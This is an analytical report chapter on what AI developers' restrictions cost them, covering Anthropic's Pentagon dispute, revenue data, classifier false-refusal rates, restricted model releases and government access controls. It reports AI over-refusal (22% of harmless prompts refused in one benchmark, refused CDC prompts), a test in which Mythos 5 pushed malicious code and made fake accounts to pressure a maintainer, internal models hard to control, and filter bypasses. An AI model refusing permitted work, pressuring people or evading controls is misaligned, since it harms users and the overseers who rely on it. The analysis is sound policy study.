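Anthropic refused one customer, the Department of War, and frightened many others. It told the district court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. By autumn, its revenue was about twelve times higher than a year earlier. The forecast may still have been reasonable, because the measures never took full effect for long and demand for Claude was growing quickly anyway.

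Restrictions can also lose a developer business even when no government objects to them. A filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks some legitimate ones, and the affected customers may switch to a competitor.

### The losses Anthropic forecast

After the orders of 27 February, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Investors raised similar concerns. Defence contractors that had built Claude into their government work began reviewing their reliance on it, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Anthropic was also losing business outside defence. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

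Anthropic forecast that if all the measures stayed in place, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. The company had an interest in describing serious harm, because it was asking the court to stop the measures. The wide range also suggests that it was largely guessing how contractors would behave. But the government did not dispute that contractors were reconsidering Claude.

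Anthropic sounded much calmer in public. On 5 March, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected. He was describing the legal reach of the formal designation, which covered only the use of Claude in contracts with the Department, while the forecast also covered the President's order and Hegseth's much broader post. Amodei was also reassuring customers who might leave, whereas the company's lawyers were trying to persuade a judge to act quickly.

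Direct sales to the government were a small part of the money at stake. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The share may have been higher before agencies started leaving, but probably not by much. The Department's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

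The larger danger to Anthropic was losing other companies as customers. If an aircraft manufacturer has 20,000 employees who use Claude and 500 of them work on military systems, Anthropic might lose those 500 users under the formal designation. It would lose the whole account under Hegseth's post, which barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

### The revenue that followed

Anthropic disclosed its finances in the autumn, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The first-quarter figures below were calculated by subtracting second-quarter figures from the half-year totals in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports on the filing.

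| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | About $4.7 billion | Not known | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | About 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| July–September | $17 billion | About 47% | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the blacklisting. That growth would have been unlikely if business customers had left in large numbers. The fear that the dispute would ruin Anthropic was therefore wrong, at least under the conditions that followed.

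However, the figures don't show that refusing the Department cost Anthropic nothing, because demand was already rising steeply before the break. Anthropic's run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year, was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. It was approaching $20 billion in early March, up from about $14 billion only weeks before, according to an article by Barbara Booth that Lightsource republished.

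These figures imply growth of around 45% a month before the dispute and around 30% a month after it. The dispute did not necessarily cause the slowdown, since fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get bigger. The figures also come from different sources, and their dates are approximate.

Growth this fast can hide a large loss. Suppose nervous contractors spent $1 billion less on Claude in the third quarter than they otherwise would have. Without that loss, Anthropic's revenue would have been $18 billion, almost 13 times the previous year's figure instead of 12 times. Nobody could detect the loss from the accounts, and three such quarters would add up to the "multiple billions" that Anthropic forecast.

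The district court also limited the damage by suspending most of the measures on 26 March. The aircraft manufacturer could then keep using Claude for its civilian work. Anthropic's forecast assumed that all the measures would stay in force, so later revenue is not a proper test of it.

But the Department kept replacing Claude, and by mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, Fortune reported. So Anthropic probably lost much of its revenue from the Department itself.

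Anthropic warned in its own filing that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February measures, but did not specify the size of any loss (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases however the lawsuits end (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Such warnings are weak evidence of actual losses, because companies selling shares list almost everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. Deccan Chronicle points out that SpaceX gave a similar warning about its relations with US agencies.

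Anthropic was also unusually able to absorb a financial shock. At the end of June it had $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments, according to Kedrosky's *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (2026). A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors might have run out of money before a court could help, so copying Anthropic would be much riskier for such a company, even with the same legal arguments and judge.

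### The slower summer

Growth slowed in the third quarter, and Anthropic made an operating loss again, but none of the reported factors concerns the Pentagon. Nolan reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

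In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds his own explanations: customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and demand may dip in summer. He also mentions the 30-day data retention rule for Fable.

The retention rule is the only one of these explanations that is a restriction. A hospital or law firm may be unable to let a supplier keep its documents for a month, even if it likes the model. Mowshowitz does not estimate how much revenue the rule cost, but because it applied to ordinary customers, it could easily have cost more than refusing one military customer.

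The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June also interrupted Anthropic's sales. The Commerce Department had restricted exports of the two models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's refusal of the Department led to this interruption. Fortune reported that while Anthropic's staff were in Washington arguing against the restrictions, Hegseth boasted on social media of having "kicked Anthropic out of our building". His post suggests that he was still hostile, but it doesn't show why a different department acted. If officials are quicker to use their powers against a company they dislike, Anthropic's refusal made such interruptions more likely and gave its customers a reason to keep a second supplier ready.

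### The consumer reaction

Many people sided with Anthropic. On 28 February, the day after the break, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store, ahead of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. According to the article that Lightsource republished, the dispute had helped Anthropic's brand with consumers.

An app ranking is a poor measure of how many people switched because it mainly reflects recent downloads. It does not count people who deleted ChatGPT, and someone who downloads Claude out of curiosity may use both apps or never open Claude again. The cause of the downloads is also uncertain. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal the night before, so some people may have been angry with OpenAI, while others may have admired Anthropic or first heard of Claude because the President attacked its maker.

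Even a large influx of consumers would have brought Anthropic little money. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, according to Kedrosky, and these are mostly businesses and software developers. If the dispute had brought in a million new subscribers paying $20 a month, they would have added $60 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. When the company filed its first draft papers for the share sale, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", as quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

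OpenAI had more to lose from a consumer boycott because ChatGPT is mainly a consumer product. The clearest effect of the public anger was the surveillance amendment to its Pentagon contract. Altman's willingness to reopen a signed agreement suggests he thought users' opinions mattered.

A refusal may also help a company to hire and keep staff. Defence officials suspected that Amodei's public statement was aimed at Anthropic employees who were upset about the Venezuela raid and at engineers in rival companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). The officials were not neutral, but their suspicion is plausible because employees of Google and OpenAI soon signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a reputation for keeping promises could be worth more to Anthropic than the Pentagon agreement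 was, although this benefit would not show up in quarterly revenue either.

### How a filter blocks legitimate work

Refusing the Department affected a small, identifiable group of customers. False refusals can affect anyone whose legitimate request resembles a harmful one.

The developer of a classifier chooses a threshold and blocks every request that scores above it. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. The developer can reduce both kinds of error at once only by building a classifier that better separates harmful requests from legitimate ones.

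Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in eleven blocked requests is harmful.

The developer could raise the threshold or add a second, more careful check for whatever the first filter flags. The table compares these choices using invented but realistic error rates. In the last row, the second check confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and clears 95% of the legitimate ones.

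| Design | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High threshold (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Low threshold, then a second check | About 903 | About 97 | About 500 | 64% |

Raising the threshold lets through almost 9,000 more legitimate requests and 150 more harmful ones. Most developers would accept that if the harmful requests were for spam, but they might not if the requests were for help with a biological weapon, since a single success could kill thousands of people. A developer that uses one threshold for every subject will therefore be too strict about some and too lax about others.

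False refusals probably do more commercial damage as customers give models longer jobs. A rate that would only annoy someone in a chat could make a model useless as an agent, which carries out a task in many steps. An agent might send 200 requests while rewriting a piece of software. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of requests at random, the chance that the agent finishes without a false block is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If it wrongly blocks 0.05%, the chance is about 90%. Real false blocks are not random, so most jobs would do better than this and a few much worse.

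Customers who pay by usage can leave easily because no subscription ties them to one developer. A software company can program its product to send a request to a competitor's model whenever Claude refuses it. Anthropic loses little revenue from one refused request, but it may lose the whole account once the customer has connected another model and finds that it performs just as well.

### Measured rates of false refusal

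Developers have substantially reduced false refusals in ordinary use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, tested filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They sent Claude 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to trick it into giving dangerous answers. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. An earlier prototype had also resisted attackers well, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

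The filters also made the model about 24% more expensive to run. Customers may pay for this through higher prices, even if the filters never block their requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) improved on this. Its system works like the one in the last row of the table. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful one. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 requests per million. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of false refusals was lower. Both papers come from Anthropic and describe its own products. They cover a narrow group of weapons, so a filter for surveillance might do much worse.

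Models do much worse on tests with harder questions. *FORTRESS* (Knight and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the data company Scale AI, pairs 500 dangerous prompts about national security and public safety with harmless prompts on similar subjects. It scores models from 0 to 100 on how dangerous their answers are and how often they refuse the harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low danger score of 14 but refused almost 22% of the harmless prompts, the highest rate of any model tested. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% of them but had a danger score of 66.

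Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores don't show which company's products are stricter today. They do show that the trade-off between caution and usefulness can differ between models. OpenAI's o1 had a danger score of 22, somewhat worse than Claude's, but it refused only about 5% of the harmless prompts, a quarter as many as Claude.

The 22% and 0.05% figures differ largely because they come from different kinds of requests. Most real traffic consists of emails, code and homework, which a weapons filter should not mistake for an attack. The harmless prompts in *FORTRESS* are all close to a forbidden subject, as are the daily questions of a virologist or a police analyst. If disease researchers sent 10,000 of a million requests, and a filter wrongly blocked 500 of theirs and no others, the developer would report a false refusal rate of 0.05%, although the rate for those researchers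 would be 5%.

None of these experiments measured whether anyone stopped paying. Developers have the records to find out. They could compare customers whose legitimate requests they blocked with similar customers they did not block, and check how many in each group were still paying six months later. Until they publish such a comparison, a low refusal rate is good evidence that most customers are unaffected, but it is weak evidence about specialists, who may be among the most valuable customers.

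### The disease-control agency

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was one of those specialists. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The district court does not describe these prompts or say how many there were. Claude most likely refused them because the CDC has to ask how dangerous germs spread and survive, and such questions trigger guardrails against biological weapons.

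Anthropic took time to fix the problem, which it described as "now almost resolved" in its emails with the Department of War from December 2025. The difficulty was probably less in the filter itself than in working out which users to exempt. A prompt about growing anthrax may be routine from a CDC laboratory but alarming from an anonymous account, and a classifier cannot distinguish the two from the wording alone.

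Even so, false refusals do not seem to be why Anthropic lost the agency as a customer. The agency's parent, the health department, announced only after the President's order of 27 February that it would disable its business version of Claude.

The refusals hurt Anthropic more in court, where the government's lawyers referred to them repeatedly. The appeals court gave interrupted government tasks as one of its reasons for upholding the Department's designation. The refusals, which were a few blocked prompts at a health agency, may therefore have helped the Department keep Anthropic out of defence work.

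The CDC had advantages that few customers share. Anthropic knew the agency, had good reason to trust it, and was trying to win more government business. A university laboratory with the same questions would have to prove that its work was legitimate, perhaps to a company that had never heard of it. The laboratory might well try another developer's model first.

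## Can a developer hold back its strongest models?

Because a filter mainly checks the wording of a request, a developer may also want to check who is asking. Restricted release means offering a model, or a version with fewer filters, only to users the developer has approved. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, mainly for computer security, where finding a flaw takes the same skill whether someone wants to fix it or use it to break in.

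### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

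Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare. The main criterion is that a successful attack on the organisation's software could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

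These criteria protect many people with few approvals. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a village clinic benefits without using Mythos. But the clinic may also run a booking system written by a local contractor, and nobody in the programme would check that system. Brett Goldstein argued in The New York Times that the model put individuals and small teams at a disadvantage.

Other critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger for publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the launch with OpenAI's 2019 promotion of GPT-2, a far weaker model. Anthropic's own tests partly supported this view. Mythos Preview took full control of a simplified copy of the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs, and without them the rate fell below 5%. But two weeks after the launch,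 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced that it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the real browser. At that point there was better evidence that the model could find flaws than that it could exploit them.

Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private Discord channel got around the restriction and gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, using details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. Anthropic's control therefore depended on other companies' security as well as on its choice of partners.

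### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with heavy filters and gave some Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the threshold. The classifiers block plainly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws), and ambiguous ones, such as searching code for flaws. They also block a wide band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Most jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a filter) open up only a narrow range of requests, so with a wide margin, an attacker who finds one will usually get some harmless answers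 but no dangerous ones. The margin also causes the classifiers to wrongly refuse more requests from ordinary programmers.

A week before launching Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level hacking skills to everyone. The launch doesn't flatly contradict this, because Anthropic withheld many of those skills and accepted imprecise filters to do so. The company also says it doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch. Still, it is hard to believe that the safeguards became robust enough in the final week.

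Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had also limited how well the model could help with AI research, and had not made this clear to users. A day after launch, researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and it dropped the policy. Whatever Anthropic's reason, the limit would have hurt its competitors.

### OpenAI's identity checks

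OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and expanded it a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI seemed to criticise its rival when it said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by checking their identities, and to automate the checks over time.

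OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how the levels of access differ with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that exploits the flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one and tried it on a dummy server, which helps a defender check that a repair works, but it would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure, built that attack too.

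An identity check does not show whose server a user is attacking, so a genuine security consultant could pass it and then turn the tools on a competitor's website. OpenAI therefore also monitors how people use the models. It warns that customers may get less access if it cannot see their requests, for example because they have opted out of data retention or use another company's platform.

Anthropic's short list was easier to monitor but left out most legitimate defenders. OpenAI's approach admits more of them, and probably more impostors. The two programmes have since become more alike. OpenAI selects the users of its most permissive models much as Anthropic did, and since 6 October Anthropic has let security professionals apply for three levels of access with fewer filters. All three include Mythos 5.1, which was previously open only to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to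 Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI also varied access to its next major model by type of user. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating from the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later but limited access to its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might wrongly stop long tasks unrelated to security.

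### Governments that wanted Mythos

After the district court suspended the President's order, agencies that had dropped Claude were free to use it again. Bloomberg reported that by mid-April the US Treasury was seeking access to Mythos. Hours after Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called in the heads of large banks to warn them about it, and several banks then tested it at the officials' urging. The National Security Agency also used Mythos, even though the Department of War was still excluding Anthropic.

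The agency's use of Mythos is hard to reconcile with the Department's stated fears of sabotage. But it doesn't prove those fears were false, since an analyst can check each flaw the model reports before acting on it.

Allied officials mostly approved of the restriction. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and the president of the European Central Bank, Christine Lagarde, both praised Anthropic for it. Britain's AI Security Institute got access early enough to publish test results within a week. But all the launch partners Anthropic named were American. European banks had no access to the model, and by May the French developer Mistral was building one for them. Such restrictions can give foreign governments a reason to support their own suppliers, even when they are meant to protect everyone's software.

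### Washington takes over the list

On 2 June the President signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful new models, according to Fortune (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This requirement led Anthropic to withdraw both models for all users, because it had no reliable way to check their nationality.

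Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, had found a way past Fable's filters, and the government had learned of their report. The researchers had got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same exploit. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the standard behind the directive would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied it to every developer.

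Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and wanted its product back on sale. But if they are accurate, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. That risk might justify requiring a licence for those countries, but it is harder to see why it required one for ordinary users in countries such as Canada.

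The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the order treated using a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export unless the technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the Department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not have that power when it issued the order. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

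On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list of users "at any time". During that period, a cabinet member had the final say over who could use Anthropic's most restricted model.

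The Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also raised more false alarms in routine programming. The company had also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Its foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5, because the approval covered only a set of US organisations.

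OpenAI faced similar pressure. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, and calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that this was a request and not a binding order, but OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor, so it may not have been entirely free to refuse.

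OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The limits ended after about two weeks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official then denied that the government had given OpenAI clearance and said the company needed none. So it is unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had simply released the model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a statute with clear rules and a transparent process.

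### Limits by country and ownership

Anthropic does not sell in China, and in September 2025 it extended this restriction to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it does not serve. Anthropic argued that the Chinese state can compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services. It also feared that they would use Claude for military work or train competing models on its answers.

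Ownership is easier to check than nationality because it usually appears in company records. But a rule based on ownership also blocks harmless uses. For example, a toy maker in Singapore with a Chinese parent company loses access even if it only wants help with its packaging. Some staff also disliked the politics. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that autumn, gave the company's statements about China as one of his reasons.

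The New York Times reported that in April a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's representatives at a conference in Singapore to give Beijing access to Mythos, and they refused. US officials thought the Chinese government was behind the request, but China's embassy denied it. Such refusals keep Chinese organisations from using Claude openly, but they don't stop Chinese developers from building their own capable models.

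### How much time restriction buys

Holding a model back is meant to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get a model as good. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has published the most useful evidence on how much time defenders have. It has models attack simulated computer networks. One network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

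| Reported in 2026 | Model | Result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts | No active defenders |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Became the second model to finish one of the networks | No active defenders |
| May | A newer Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and an industrial network in 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
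| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025 | No active defenders |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Took over the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run | No active defenders, safeguards off, extra starting access because of a setup error |

The April result made the danger of Mythos more credible, since AISI had no stake in selling it. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest individual tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos therefore gave defenders only those two weeks before a model of similar skill was publicly available.

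OpenAI's public version had filters against hacking, so attackers did not get all of the model's hacking skill. Epoch AI notes that sceptics have pointed to the lack of a catastrophe after the launch. That could mean the filters worked, criminals were slow to adopt the model, or people had overstated the danger.

Open-weight models are a better measure of how long defenders have to prepare, because anyone can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with closed models on 70 short tasks, allowing five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. The best open model performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune them for the tests.

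AISI warned against assuming the same gap for Mythos Preview, because that model and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances. The same gap would have meant an open model matching Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In July, AISI and its US counterpart found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models, and AISI's list of publications up to late October includes no open model that had caught up with Mythos Preview. Restriction and filters together therefore probably gave defenders at least half a year before they had to face models with that level of skill and no safeguards.

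Defenders used only part of that time well. By June the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. But people have to confirm each flaw, report it and write a fix. Patrick Garrity, a security researcher, estimated in September that software makers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws found with Mythos. His figure probably leaves out many private fixes, since Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws. Even so, a longer restriction would help little if the number of people fixing flaws stayed the same.

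Old restrictions also become pointless as models improve. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length grows by about a third in nine weeks, the time between when Mythos Preview was announced and when Fable 5 went on sale.

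AISI's December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the range for $168 in computing costs, even though it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran the test without OpenAI's filters, so it doesn't show whether they would have stopped a customer from doing the same. However, when the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware for its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the most difficult group.

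### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also decide not to release a model at all. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

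OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic has good grounds for this. Lists of approved users protect against people who misuse a model, but not against a model that does harm nobody asked for. During a test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI, which ran the test, had left internet access on and turned the hacking safeguards off. The test conditions were loose, but a developer's own engineers may also work with fewer safeguards than customers do, and their models may have access to the company's code. A thief who copied an internal model's weights would get it without any outside filters.

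Internal use is easier to monitor, since it involves a few thousand employees rather than hundreds of millions of customers. The company can also use the model to find weaknesses in its own defences. But outsiders would have less chance to discover problems with the model, the way Amazon's researchers discovered problems with Fable. The company would also have a tool for hacking and research that nobody else could match or examine, and governments might not know how powerful it was.

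Anthropic makes money by releasing models, so it has an interest in arguing that withholding them does not solve the problem. The argument is still sound, but it is not a reason to release them. If a model is dangerous even to the people who built it, it is safer to limit its use inside the company too, or to delay training the next one.

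## Do competitors supply what one developer refuses?

If a developer turns down a customer and a competitor supplies the same thing, the refusal costs the developer money and protects nobody. The strength of this substitution argument depends on how likely a competitor is to step in, how soon it could do so, and how good its product is.

### The arithmetic of refusing alone

If a rival supplies the same use with probability s after one developer refuses, the refusal prevents only a share 1 − s of that use on average. Suppose an agency wants to link purchased location records to ten million named people, and s is 0.9. A refusal then has a one-in-ten chance of sparing all ten million, or an average of one million people spared. Refusing may still be worth losing the contract if the use is bad enough.

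The 10% figure assumes that the rival's model is equally good and arrives immediately. The table relaxes both assumptions for a programme that would have run for three years. The 80% figure is invented, and seven months is roughly how long the Department of War took to replace Claude.

| Assumptions | Share supplied anyway | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A rival steps in with probability 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
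| Its model also does the job only 80% as well | 72% | 28% |
| It also takes seven months to install | 58% | 42% |

Small frictions can therefore make a lone refusal about four times as effective. But a worse model does not always do less harm. It may find fewer of the people an agency is looking for, but it may also link records to the wrong people. The delay helps only if the customer has to go without a model in the meantime.

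The arithmetic also covers only outcomes. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a laboratory that works on chemical weapons offers a job to George, a chemist who opposes them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Someone who thinks George is responsible for the work he takes part in can say he should refuse, even though the other chemist will develop the weapons faster.

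Anthropic can defend its surveillance ban in the same way, since it objects to the practice itself. Its ban on autonomous weapons rests mainly on Claude's unreliability, so a competitor's substitute is a bigger problem for that ban. If the Department puts a less reliable model into the same weapon, Anthropic's refusal has made the weapon more dangerous.

### Holding out together

If every supplier refused, s would be zero. Suppose each of eight suppliers refuses with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.9^8, or about 43%. For that chance to reach 90%, each supplier would have to refuse with a probability of almost 99%.

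A high value of s does not require unscrupulous rivals. If a developer has seven competitors and each is 72% likely to refuse, the chance that at least one agrees is about 90%.

Companies do not decide independently, though. They hire from the same pool of researchers and answer to the same public, so a shared norm could lead them all to refuse. If each of eight suppliers has a 90% chance of refusing, that could raise the chance that all eight refuse from 43% to as much as 90%. A determined customer makes a united refusal less likely. In February 2026, while the Department was threatening Anthropic, three other leading developers were negotiating their own terms with it, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Department could reward whichever company gave way first, and each company that gave way left the others with less to gain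 by refusing.

Developers also take a legal risk if they agree with each other to refuse. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington had broken competition law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. AI companies with a moral objection could say that they were not seeking money, but few corporate lawyers would want to test that argument in court. A statute would achieve the same result without the legal risk.

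### How quickly rivals replaced Claude

The Department had a substitute before Anthropic refused its final demand. Warren cites an Axios report of 23 February that xAI had agreed to let the Department use Grok in classified systems. OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. So s was effectively 1 for the contract itself.

Putting other models to work took much longer.

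| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the break |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | OpenAI announces its agreement | 0 |
| 17 March | The Department's AI chief says starting the change will take over a month | 18 |
| 1 May | Eight companies agree to supply classified networks | 63 |
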